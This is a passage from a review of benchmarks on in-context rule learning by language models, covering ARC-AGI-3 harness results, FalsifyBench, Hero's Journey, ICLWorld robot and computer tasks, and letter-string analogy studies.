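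Memory also matters at every level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much Astra thinks before replying. With the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% without it. If that setting leaves little private reasoning to preserve, most of that difference probably comes from keeping a better record of the game. ARC Prize has not published scores with only one of the two features switched on, so their separate effects are unknown.

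### The dispute over fair settings

ARC Prize had reasons to distrust harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested them on the rest. With one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. The harness contained strategies that people had worked out, so a high score partly measured those people's intelligence. A system called Reki, for example, came second in a contest for open-source agents. According to ARC Prize (2026), it has a hand-written rule that stops the agent clicking on a type of object if clicking it never changes anything, so the software does some of the exploring for the model.

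OpenAI objected that a bare harness isn't neutral either. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its products preserve that reasoning, so a test that deletes it measures the models under conditions few users would encounter. ARC Prize may also have treated the companies' models unequally by using an older OpenAI interface that lacked features already present in Anthropic's.

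François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. He said harnesses built for the benchmark were still off limits, but general settings available to every customer were fair, provided testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize's policy is now to report the two kinds of result separately.

The argument returned when Astra came out. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% adapter score, while The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed to the 62.7% standard score. That headline overstates the harness's role, because the adapter contains no information about the games and the model still had to find every rule itself. Human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. The adapter score is the better guide to whether a model can learn unfamiliar rules from its context, because the standard harness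 removes part of that context. The standard score is more useful for comparing models under equal conditions. GPT-6.2 wasn't the leader on that score in November, as Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

### What Astra did in the games

Astra kept compact notes in a shorthand that it invented for each game. In one game, s5i5, the player clicks on controls to rotate a hub and change the lengths of coloured mechanisms. Astra's notes on the final level had three parts:

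- The state of the game. "Lengths: 14=1" means that the mechanism in colour 14 has length 1.
- The controls. "14+=(59,11)" means that clicking on the cell at coordinates (59,11) lengthens that mechanism.
- The plan. "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" lists changes to the mechanisms in colours 8 and 10, in order.

Suppose each click on (59,11) adds one unit. From the first two notes, Astra can predict that two clicks will bring the mechanism in colour 14 to length 3. Before taking any action, it can check a whole plan this way and discard it if, for example, a mechanism would end up too long. The plan in the notes changes the mechanism in colour 8 twice and the one in colour 10 in between, so the order matters and the intermediate lengths have to be right. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's more precise and dense.

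Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the notes vindicating but said the key question was how robust the ability is. The games alone can't show this, because they all have the same kind of screen and controls.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after models learned to finish the games, but it found that once leading models understand a game's mechanics, they generally play about as efficiently as people. However, Astra's run cost $17,332 for 55 hidden games, or about $315 each, whereas ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted, plus a bonus for finishing.

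ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a separate harness that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and the guards' patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The people in the study had no such tools, so comparing these runs with theirs would be unfair.

Small models can also do well by writing code. In June, a system from Tufa Labs led the open-source contest with a 27-billion-weight model that plays by writing Python. Its developers found that the model did better when it improvised than when it used hand-made tools. Tufa Labs later won the full competition with 72.56% on hidden games. However, entrants can build and train their systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so this is weaker evidence than Astra's result for the claim that a general model can learn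 unfamiliar games from its context.

### Good at grids, bad at games

Some models do very well on the grid puzzles but score very low on the games. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, at 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has almost the same grid scores, 96.5% and 83.9%, but scores 72.44% on the games. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is closer to Inkling, with 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on the games in its October version.

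One explanation is that finding a rule in given examples and collecting useful examples are separate skills, and Inkling has only the first. Another is that training on ARC-like puzzles inflates grid scores without helping much in the games. The harness could also be responsible, since the list doesn't show which one each model used. GPT-5.6 also had excellent grid scores but scored 7.8% on the games, and OpenAI's experiment showed that part of its trouble was memory. Inkling's 2.55% could therefore understate its ability to learn rules, but it does show that a high grid score doesn't guarantee that a model can explore an unfamiliar environment and use what it finds.

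Even a perfect score on the games would be limited evidence of how well a model learns new rules in the real world. ARC Prize describes the games as tightly bounded, with deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals, and says they lack the real world's complexity and open-endedness. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, so one trial can establish what a button does in that state. In a noisy environment, a learner would need repeated trials to tell a real effect from chance. Each level also has a definite win condition, so the player always gets a clear signal when it has succeeded.

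### Choosing tests that could fail

The game scores don't directly show how a model chooses its experiments. An agent may score badly because it ran uninformative experiments, or because it ran informative ones and drew the wrong conclusion. Other researchers have studied the choice of experiments itself.

*IDEA* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces 300 text puzzles with hidden rules. In one type, the agent combines strings of letters in a "reactor" to produce a target string. Suppose that combining AB with C gives ACB. The agent might conclude that the second string always goes inside the first. If combining AB with CDE then gives CDABE, the first string has gone inside the second, so that conclusion is wrong. A better hypothesis is that the shorter string goes inside the longer one.

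Their method, also called IDEA, prompts the model to state a hypothesis, plan a test, and revise the hypothesis based on the result. On five models, including GPT-4o, it raised success rates by roughly 10% over a method without explicit hypotheses and reduced repeated actions by 30%. The models still explored less efficiently than the 50 people who tried the puzzles, and tended to keep their first hypothesis when evidence contradicted it. All five models are now far behind the leading ones.

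*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) examined a more specific weakness, the tendency to test a guess only with examples that fit it. The psychologist Peter Wason studied this in people in 1960. He told them that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and let them propose other triples to find out what it was. Many guessed "even numbers increasing by two" and tried triples such as 8, 10, 12. The answer was always yes, because the real rule was any increasing sequence. They could have discovered their mistake by trying a triple that broke their own rule but fit the real one, such as 1, 2, 3.

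Trying an example that fits your hypothesis is a *positive test*, and trying one that doesn't is a *negative test*. If the hypothesis is too broad, only a positive test can refute it, by finding an example that fits the hypothesis but breaks the rule. If the hypothesis is too narrow, only a negative test can refute it, because every example that fits the hypothesis also follows the rule.

FalsifyBench is a version of Wason's task that uses words instead of numbers, because models have probably seen the original in training. In one game, the model starts with "pocketed bat", "skimmer" (a bird) and "tarsius glis" (a primate), and the hidden rule is "animals". A natural first guess is "vertebrates". Proposing a dog, a trout and an eagle would get a yes, which fits both rules. Proposing an ant, a crab and a squid would be a negative test, because none of them is a vertebrate, and a yes would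 refute the guess. A hammer, a chair and a lamp would also be a negative test, but the answer would be no, which again fits both rules. A useful negative test has to fall outside the current hypothesis but inside a plausible wider one.

The researchers chose 100 games in five broad categories: animals, artefacts, body parts, food and plants. The starting words always came from a narrower category than the rule, to encourage guesses that were too narrow. On each turn, a model either proposed three items and gave its current hypothesis, or made a final guess. It had 20 turns, and a wrong final guess didn't end the game. A second copy of the same model answered the questions.

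GPT-5.2-Chat scored highest of the 12 models, with 75%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. The best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 41%, and the others without it scored between 33% and 35%. Extended reasoning did not guarantee a high score, since GPT-5-Nano, a small reasoning model, scored only 12%.

Models that ran fewer positive tests tended to win more often. The share of positive tests was 27% for GPT-5.2-Chat and between 66% and 82% for the models without extended reasoning. In a statistical model of all 1,200 games, raising the share of positive tests by ten percentage points cut the odds of success by about a third. Errors by the copy that answered the questions had no clear effect, although the researchers checked only one test and one guess per game.

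To see whether the tests were useful, the study used GPT-5-Mini to label how each hypothesis related to the true rule. For almost every model, the hypothesis was too narrow in more than half of the turns, so only a negative test could have refuted it. GPT-OSS-20B refuted its hypothesis in 59% of its tests, compared with 18% for Llama-4-Maverick.

In failed games, models were also more likely to hold hypotheses that only partly overlapped with the true rule. Some proposed rules about spelling, such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one such rule in 92% of the games it lost. These proposals may not have caused the losses. Lost games run to the turn limit, which gives a model more chances to propose something odd, and a model may turn to spelling only after its better ideas have failed.

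The link between negative tests and success is also a correlation. The researchers did not change how a given model tested its guesses and see whether it won more often, so a generally stronger model might do both better. The hidden rules are also familiar categories, so a model that finds "animals" has retrieved a concept it already had. FalsifyBench is therefore a better measure of how models gather evidence than of whether they can learn a new rule. Its best model is also much older than Astra. Bertolazzi and colleagues built the games so that negative tests would usually be the right choice, so a model that used them out of habit would do well here but badly in games where its first guesses were too broad.

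## Acting on a demonstrated rule in Hero's Journey and ICLWorld

Hero's Journey and ICLWorld are 2026 benchmarks in which an agent has to infer a rule from demonstrations and then act on it over many steps. Most of the evidence is already in the prompt, whereas players in ARC-AGI-3 collect their own. An agent can fail by inferring the wrong rule, or by inferring the right one and failing to carry it out.

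### The rules in Hero's Journey

Hero's Journey is a text game with tasks such as defeating the guardian of a castle. In the basic sequence, the hero goes to the shop, buys a weapon, goes to the guardian, and defeats it. The guardian's class (such as ranger) and role (such as berserker) determine what else the hero has to do, but the instructions don't explain how. The model has to infer this from demonstrations of earlier heroes who succeeded.

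In the *attribute* tasks, class and role determine which weapon to buy. In the *procedural* tasks, they determine an extra step, such as performing a ritual or drinking a potion, which comes before or after buying the weapon. Both families use the same four forms of rule:

- Additive: class and role each contribute a number, and the answer is the sum.
- Compositional: class controls one property of the answer, and role controls another.
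- Conditional: class determines which property the role controls.
- Override: class determines the answer, except that one special role always gives the same answer, whatever the class.

The table works through all eight tasks for a guardian who is a ranger and a berserker.

| Rule form | Weapon (attribute task) | Extra step (procedural task) |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Size 3: ranger adds 2, berserker adds 1 | Two rituals before buying: ranger and berserker add one each |
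| Compositional | Colossal and grey: ranger means colossal, berserker means grey | Ritual after buying: ranger means ritual, berserker means after |
| Conditional | Short and crimson: for rangers, role sets the size and the colour is always crimson | Potion before buying: for rangers, role sets the action and the timing is always before |
| Override | Standard size, the default for rangers | Ritual before buying, the default for rangers |

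The conditional rule is the hardest to see from one case. If the guardian is a captain instead of a ranger, the weapon is always long and the role determines its colour, so a berserker captain requires a long crimson weapon. "Berserker" therefore means "short" for a ranger and "crimson" for a captain. In the override task, the special role is chirurgeon, which always requires a "great" weapon.

Zheng and colleagues chose demonstrations that identify the rule. Suppose a model learning the additive rule sees that a ranger who is a prophet requires size 4, and a merchant who is a berserker requires size 2. These two demonstrations don't determine what size a ranger who is a berserker requires, because the 4 could be 2 + 2 or 3 + 1. A third demonstration, in which a merchant who is a prophet requires size 3, shows that changing merchant to ranger adds one, so a ranger who is a berserker requires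 size 3.

For the override rule, the special role has to appear with at least two classes in the demonstrations. If the only chirurgeon were a ranger, the demonstrations would also fit a rule that gives rangers the great weapon. One test question then pairs the special role with a class that never appeared with it. For the conditional rule, each class has to appear with at least two roles, to show which property changes. The prompt contains between three and nine useful demonstrations, mixed with four distractors that follow no pattern.

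### How models and people did

A model could succeed without inferring anything by trying every weapon in turn, so the main score is the success rate multiplied by an efficiency score. If n is the number of attempts that trying everything would take, and t is the attempt on which the model succeeds, then

efficiency = (n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

The additive weapon task has five possible sizes, so n is 5. Success on the first attempt scores 1, on the second 0.375, on the third about 0.17, and on the fifth 0. (The paper's worked example gives 0.42 for the third attempt, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

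Zheng and colleagues also asked each model to describe the rule in its own words. Another language model graded the description as wrong, partly right or right. Its grades agreed with those of two human graders about as well as the two humans agreed with each other.

The table averages the published scores within each family of tasks, as percentages.

| | Efficient success, attribute | Efficient success, procedural | Stating the rule, attribute | Stating the rule, procedural |
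|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven people | 68 | 60 | 79 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71 | 30 | 47 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69 | 21 | 37 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46 | 18 | 24 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 37 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 32 | 21 | 13 | 2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 26 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

Across all eight tasks, people beat the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, by 13 points on efficient success and 30 points on stating the rule. The whole success gap comes from the procedural tasks, since GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better than people at choosing weapons. Seven people is a small sample, and each tried only one version of each task. They also lost points for slips such as mistyping a name, even when they knew the rule.

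The results are weak evidence of how well the best models of June 2026 would do. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash are the smaller, cheaper versions in their families, and two of the open models have only about 30 billion weights. Every model was also limited to 512 tokens per reply and told to give a brief reason with each action, which left little room to compare possible rules.

Some evidence suggests that the models used the rules. Models that stated a rule better also tended to succeed more efficiently, with a correlation of 0.54. In a more direct test, Zheng and colleagues varied the number of useful demonstrations given to GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B. On most tasks, scores rose until there were enough demonstrations to identify the rule, then levelled off even when that number doubled. If the models had benefited simply from seeing more examples, their scores would have kept rising.

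The conditional weapon task was an exception, because scores peaked when there were too few demonstrations and then fell. This is probably because models copied weapons from the demonstrations. If the demonstrations contain only two different weapons and one of them is the right answer, a model that copies at random will be right half the time. More demonstrations bring in more weapons, which lowers the odds. Copying may also help explain why Gemini scored 60% on the override weapon task but zero on stating its rule.

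To test whether acting makes the tasks harder, the researchers asked two models for the answer directly, without playing the game. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on direct questions was 10 points above its game score for attribute tasks and 27 points above for procedural ones, even though the game gives partial credit for later attempts and the direct question allows only one. Some of the 27 points may come from hints, because the procedural question mentioned that some guardians require extra steps and listed the possible actions and timings, while the game prompt warned only that the stated rules might be incomplete. Qwen also did better on direct questions for attribute tasks, but it did 11 points worse on them for procedural tasks, perhaps because trial and error in the game helped it.

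Replacing the names with nonsense such as "krev_A" made almost no difference to GPT-5.4-mini's performance, and Qwen did 13 points better on attribute tasks with the nonsense names. The rules were arbitrary, so knowing what a ranger is doesn't help and could mislead the model.

Some prompting methods raised the average score. IDEA, the hypothesis-revising method from the previous section, added 10 points. Asking a model to propose several rules and check each one against every demonstration added 6, and having it learn general strategies from failed attempts added 5. ReAct, which asks for a written thought before each action, made no difference. The reliable gains were on attribute tasks. When Qwen proposed and checked several rules, its score on the compositional weapon task rose from 42% to 87%, so its original score understated what it could infer. None of the methods reliably improved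 the procedural scores.

### Three rules for each task in ICLWorld

ICLWorld, released in November 2026, tests much stronger models on 110 computer tasks and 50 robot tasks. Each task has a goal and three versions of the rule for reaching it. In one computer task, the agent has to rewrite three notification messages. Version A requires a lowercase first letter followed by capitals, version B requires a capital followed by lowercase, and version C requires a capital at the start of every word. In one robot task, the agent loads four coloured blocks into a box in a set order that differs in each version.

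The agent gets the rule either as text or as a video of a person applying it. Videos for computer tasks are screen recordings, while those for robot tasks show human hands moving real objects. Liu and colleagues built 30 environments and recorded 630 videos for the benchmark.

In the robot tasks, the agent controls a simulated two-armed robot through an on-screen control panel. It sees images from cameras on the robot's head and wrists, and chooses how far to move or rotate each arm and when to close a gripper. It is not given the objects' positions. In both kinds of task, a program checks the final state against the rule, for example by reading the saved messages or the positions of the blocks.

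The main experiment used only version C. These are the success rates, as percentages:

| Model | Computer, text | Computer, video | Robot, text | Robot, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 26.0 | 28.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.5 | 77.3 | 24.0 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 33.6 | 29.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35.5 | 28.2 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 28.2 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.6 | 14.5 | 12.0 | 4.0 |

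Averaged over text and video, Opus 5.5 succeeded on 82% of computer tasks and 27% of robot tasks, while Astra succeeded on 76% and 26%. Both did about as well with video as with text. The other four models did 6 percentage points better with text on computer tasks. Across all models, text helped most when the rule was a hidden criterion, such as which items to select. It made little difference when the rule's result, such as an arrangement of objects, was visible at the end.

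Three models, including Astra, also tried 54 of the tasks without being given any rule. They succeeded on at most 8% of the computer tasks and none of the robot tasks. The few successes were lucky guesses. For example, one task was to add a shortcut to a conversation, and a model happened to pick the conversation with the most unread messages, as the rule required. These low success rates are good evidence that the successes in the main experiment depended on the rule in the prompt.

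The three versions show how much a score can depend on the particular rule. On the 37 computer tasks in this smaller set, Astra succeeded from video on 18 with version A, 18 with version B and 28 with version C. It succeeded with all three on 14 tasks (38%), fairly close to the maximum of 18 that its scores on A and B allow. The total is low more because Astra found versions A and B harder than because it follows rules erratically. The main experiment happened to use version C, its best.

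No version was easiest for every model. Version C was the worst for DeepSeek and GLM on computer tasks. In the number game 2048, models followed a rule to aim for a high score, which they would probably do anyway, far more often than a rule to keep the largest tile in a corner. They also had trouble when problems were labelled easy or hard by whether their ID number was odd or even, a rule that nothing on the screen suggests.

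### New instances and new environments

An agent that watches a video demonstration can succeed in the same situation by copying the actions, so ICLWorld also tests new instances and new environments. In one computer task, the agent must change the capitalisation of song titles in a music library. The *replay* level uses the songs from the demonstration, *resample* uses new songs, and *relocate* moves the task to another music application with a different layout.

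On 13 easy computer tasks, the four weaker models averaged 85% with video in replay but only 46% in resample. DeepSeek fell from 69% to 15%. With text, the combined score of all six models barely changed. The weaker models were probably copying much of what they saw in the videos. Opus 5.5 and Astra both scored 100% in replay and scored 92% and 85% in resample, so they must usually have learned something more general.

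They also kept most of their success in unfamiliar applications. With video, Astra's success rate on 37 computer tasks fell from 76% in resample to 73% in relocate, while Opus 5.5's rose from 78% to 81%. With text, Astra's rose from 68% to 70%, while Opus 5.5's fell from 78% to 70%. One task is worth almost 3 points, so these changes are small. However, the new applications had the same functions as the old ones, so the agent had to find the right controls but not reinterpret the rule.

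Robot results are harder to interpret. With video, Opus 5.5 scored 36% in replay, 27% in resample and 12% in relocate, while Astra scored 29%, 20% and 18%. The levels used slightly different sets of 14 to 17 tasks, so a single task changes the score by 6 or 7 points. Relocate also changes the robot arm, the table and physical properties such as friction, which makes the movements harder. A lower score could therefore come from worse control even if the model transferred the rule perfectly. Every robot run with a real video already involves a transfer from human hands to a simulated robot. When a simulated video replaced the real one, Astra succeeded on only one more task out of 17.

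In a harder kind of transfer, the robot must reach the same goal with an object that works differently. *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models trained for robot control. In one example, a person fills a cup from a teapot, and the robot has to use a water tap instead. Performance held steady when the layout or the look of the objects changed, but collapsed when their function changed. These models had learned through weight updates from thousands of paired human and robot demonstrations, so we can't infer from this result how Astra would do. But it points to a kind of environment shift that ICLWorld mostly doesn't test.

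### Knowing a rule and carrying it out

Before each run in the smaller set, Liu and colleagues asked the agent a multiple-choice question about the rule, in a separate copy of the conversation so that the answer could not affect the run. Astra answered 50 of 51 robot questions correctly (98%) but completed only 10 of those tasks (20%). On computer tasks, it answered 97% of the questions correctly and completed 58% of the tasks. GLM answered every robot question correctly and completed 6% of the robot tasks.

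Choosing a rule from a list is easier than stating it. In Hero's Journey, models had to describe the rule themselves, and the weaker ones often scored higher on the task than on the description. The 98% may therefore overstate how fully Astra had worked out the rules, but Astra is unlikely to have misunderstood most of the tasks it failed.

The computer tasks give a rough idea of how much of the robot gap is due to motor control. They require no precise movement, yet the gap between Astra's answers and its success is still 40 points, compared with 78 in the robot tasks. If the other difficulties were the same in both, which they are not, about half of the robot gap would come from controlling the arms and judging positions from pictures. A better test would be to count how often Astra could load the box if any order of blocks were acceptable, but Liu and colleagues do not report this.

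The way runs ended also suggests that control was a problem. Astra gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs. In one, it had the order of the blocks right and started with the correct one, but the block did not settle into place. Astra tried several times to pick it up again before giving up. Opus 5.5 more often declared a failed task finished, which suggests that it misjudged the final state from the camera images.

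Other tests varied how Astra controls a robot. In one task from *RoboDojo* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, another robot puts objects into a basket in a certain order, and the tested robot has to repeat that order with its own objects. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Astra chose each position of the robot's hands directly and succeeded in 36% of trials. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026), Astra wrote short programs using ready-made functions for moving an arm and locating an object, and its success rate on the same task was 98%.

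Astra could evidently work out the order in nearly every trial when the surrounding software helped with control. But in those trials, Si and colleagues also gave Astra a separate vision model and a higher reasoning setting. In the direct version, older camera images disappeared from the context after two turns, so Astra had to keep a written record of the order. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better perception or memory.

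Allowing more steps to correct mistakes can also raise scores substantially. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra first studied training demonstrations for each task and wrote notes and helper programs. With up to ten times the normal step limit, it scored 82% on RoboDojo, about three times its score under the normal limit. Its notes were the same in both conditions, so a lack of knowledge can't explain most of the failures under the normal limit. Extra steps alone might help less in ICLWorld, because Astra never reached the limit in its failed robot runs there.

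A demonstration can make control worse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave Astra one demonstration of the same task with the objects in different places, and compared 340 runs with matching runs that had no demonstration. Success fell from 23% to 18% when the demonstration included pictures, and to 13% when it was only text. Astra may have copied positions that were wrong for the new layout, but the researchers did not test this. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, by contrast, notes from many demonstrations raised success on four humanoid robot tasks from 71% to 91%. The benefit weakened as the tasks became less like those demonstrated.

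Models also fail in games that need only a mouse, where motor control cannot explain the failures. In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol a card explaining the rules of each puzzle. The share of rules it could state correctly rose from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%. In one game, the player removes screws to free boards and has to put each screw into an empty hole. A player who knows what each move does still has to predict what several moves will do together, because filling the last hole without freeing a board makes the level impossible to finish. When the tested models had one hole left, about three quarters of their moves filled it without freeing a board.

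*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) describes a similar failure in agents that keep written notes. In its example, an agent correctly notes that mobility is important in a board game but does not use this to rule out bad moves. To do so, the agent would have to recognise when the principle applies and check each possible move against it.

Reasoning before acting can narrow this gap. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, in a maze with a key and a locked door. They used the model's internal activity to estimate where it was and whether it had the key, and its past choices to estimate which positions it preferred. They measured how much worse its chosen move was than the best move given those estimates. This shortfall fell by 43% when the model reasoned before moving, even though its position became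 harder to read from its internal activity. In three of its failures, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still moved into the wall.

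## Letter puzzles in unfamiliar alphabets, and comparisons with people

In a letter-string analogy, one string of letters changes into another, and the solver has to make the same change to a new string. If "a b c" becomes "a b d", what does "i j k" become? Most people answer "i j l", because the last letter moved forward one place in the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles in the 1980s as a simple way to study how people make analogies. They require no exploration and almost no action, so a wrong answer is easier to trace to a failure to learn the rule than a failed robot task is.

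Each puzzle contains one demonstration, but researchers usually call the task zero-shot because the model sees no other solved puzzles. One demonstration isn't enough to determine the rule, since "replace the last letter with d" also fits and gives "i j d". Researchers mark "i j l" as correct because people generally agree on it.

### The same puzzle in two alphabets

A model has read the ordinary alphabet many times, so it might complete "i j" from familiarity. To test for this, researchers put an invented alphabet in the prompt. One such alphabet is "x y l k w b f z t n j r q a ...".

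Suppose "f z t" becomes "f z n". In this alphabet n comes right after t, so the rule is the same as before. The letter after c is s, so "d i c" becomes "d i s". A solver who used the ordinary alphabet would answer "d i d", and one who just copied the n would answer "d i n".

An alphabet can also consist of symbols. If it includes the sequence @ % ! ^ # and "@ %" becomes "@ !", then "! ^" becomes "! #".

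A solver with a general idea of "the next item in the given order" should do about as well in any of these alphabets. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) called such variants counterfactual tasks, because the procedure stays the same while the usual conditions change. They found that GPT-4 and other models mostly beat chance on variants of tasks such as deduction and writing code, but did worse than on the standard versions. A model may do worse because it relied on familiar material, or because the variant is harder in some other way, such as requiring it to keep track of a strange list. The dispute over letter puzzles was largely about which explanation is right.

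### GPT-3 against students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave letter puzzles in the ordinary alphabet to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates. The puzzles used six kinds of change: adding the next letter, replacing the last letter with the one after it in the alphabet, replacing the first letter with the one before it, removing a repeated letter, correcting a letter that was out of place, and sorting the letters. Harder puzzles added up to three differences, called generalisations, between the demonstration and the new string. For example, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i i j j k k l l" becomes "i i j j k k m m".

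GPT-3 did better than the average student. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students' odds, so if the students had solved half of the puzzles, GPT-3 would have solved about 64%. The advantage came mainly from the simplest puzzles. GPT-3 and the students tended to do badly on the same types of puzzle (correlation 0.7). GPT-3 did worse when the puzzle was written as a full sentence, but still scored within the normal range for students.

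The result shows that GPT-3 could apply these rules in a familiar alphabet, but not whether the ability depends on that alphabet. Webb and colleagues had some evidence that the ability was broader. GPT-3 did well on puzzles that required applying a change in letters to words. For example, if "a b c" becomes "a b d", then "cold cool warm" should become "cold cool hot". It also beat 40 students on digit matrices, a task the researchers invented in which the solver fills in the missing entry of a three-by-three grid of numbers.

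### Altered alphabets

Hodel and West (2023) raised the first challenge in *Response*, where they gave GPT-3 puzzles with larger steps between letters and with a shuffled alphabet. GPT-3's accuracy fell sharply on almost every kind of change, while people's remained high. The exception was removing a repeated letter, which a solver can do without knowing the order of the alphabet.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, varied the alphabet more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, made seven alphabets for each of these numbers, and wrote 60 puzzles for each alphabet. They added 420 puzzles in the ordinary alphabet and 40 in two alphabets made of symbols. None of the puzzles involved generalisations. The 136 people they recruited online solved 14 puzzles each.

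People got 75% right overall, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 35% for GPT-3.5 and 45% for GPT-4. More importantly, people's accuracy stayed roughly level across the alphabets, while the models' accuracy fell when the letters were reordered and fell further when symbols replaced them. The models also did somewhat worse than people with the ordinary alphabet, partly because the human baseline depends on who takes the test, as with the grid puzzles, and these participants outscored Webb and colleagues' students.

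The models could usually follow the order of the new alphabets. When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT-4 which letter came next, it was almost always right, even for letters that had moved. When they asked which letter came before a moved one, it was right about 97% of the time. GPT-4 could therefore identify the neighboring letters needed to solve many of the puzzles it failed.

The models' errors also differed from people's. In a sample of wrong answers, 39% of people's followed another rule that fit the demonstration, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. Both models' most common type of error was an answer that resembled the string in the puzzle but followed no rule the researchers could recognise.

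A larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), added harder puzzles and increased the number of people tested to 263. The table gives the percentage correct, averaged over all alphabets.

| Generalisations | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 49 | 35 | 45 |
| One | 36 | 33 | 18 | 27 |
| Two | 32 | 19 | 13 | 22 |
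| Three | 26 | 16 | 8 | 20 |

GPT-3's score for one generalisation leaves out the symbol alphabets, so it overstates GPT-3's performance. People had a large advantage only on the simplest puzzles. Their accuracy also fell substantially when a puzzle combined symbols with one generalisation, so their robustness has limits too.

These experiments are good evidence that the three models' skill depended partly on the familiar alphabet, at least when they had to answer without a chain of thought.

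### Was the problem counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argued that the altered puzzles tested counting as well as analogy. To use a shuffled alphabet, they said, a solver has to convert letters into positions by counting along a list, and language models were known to count badly. If so, GPT-4 might understand the rule but fail to apply it because it gets the letters' positions wrong.

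They tested this with a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. The puzzles used the shuffled alphabet shown earlier, with steps of one or two places. For comparison, 99 people each solved six puzzles with steps of one, and 97 others each solved six with steps of two.

In one puzzle, "q a h v" becomes "q a h m", and the solver has to change "k w b f" in the same way. GPT-4 wrote code to look up each letter's position. Counting from zero, the letters in the first string are at positions 12, 13, 14 and 15, and those in the second are at 12, 13, 14 and 17, so GPT-4 concluded that the last letter moves forward two places. It then ran more code to move f forward two places, which gave the correct answer, "k w b t". The prompt had not told it to use code or consider positions.

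In the journal version, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) reported that GPT-4 alone solved 21.7% of the puzzles. When it could write and run code, it did about as well as people, with no statistically detectable difference. When they told the code-writing version not to run code, it scored 22.5%, so the improvement came from running code. Asking ordinary GPT-4 to reason step by step helped a little but left it well below people. When asked how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, GPT-4 was correct only 10.8% of the time for distances of up to two places in either direction.

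The overall score hides large differences between kinds of puzzle. The 2024 version of the paper lists the errors GPT-4 made with code on 120 puzzles, 20 of each kind, from which its scores follow:

| Kind of change | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Move the last letter forward | 19 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 18 |
| Move the first letter back | 16 |
| Add the next letter | 11 |
| Sort | 6 |
| Correct a letter out of place | 0 |

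The nine failures at adding a letter support the counting explanation. In all nine puzzles, the step was two, but GPT-4 assumed it was one and didn't use code to measure it.

Sorting and correcting went badly for a different reason. A demonstration can fit more than one rule, a problem that better counting would not solve. In one sorting puzzle, "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w", which puts the letters into the order of the invented alphabet but also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters". For the new string "h r q a j", sorting gives "j r q a h" but swapping gives "h a q r j". Of GPT-4's 34 errors on these two kinds of puzzle, 22 followed an alternative rule that fit the demonstration.

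Lewis and Mitchell rejected the premise that the puzzles require counting. A solver doesn't need to know that c is the 24th letter to see that s comes next. Hofstadter had also meant the puzzles to exclude arithmetic on letters, so turning the letters into number sequences avoids what the puzzles were designed to test. Webb and colleagues replied that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 found this conversion by itself.

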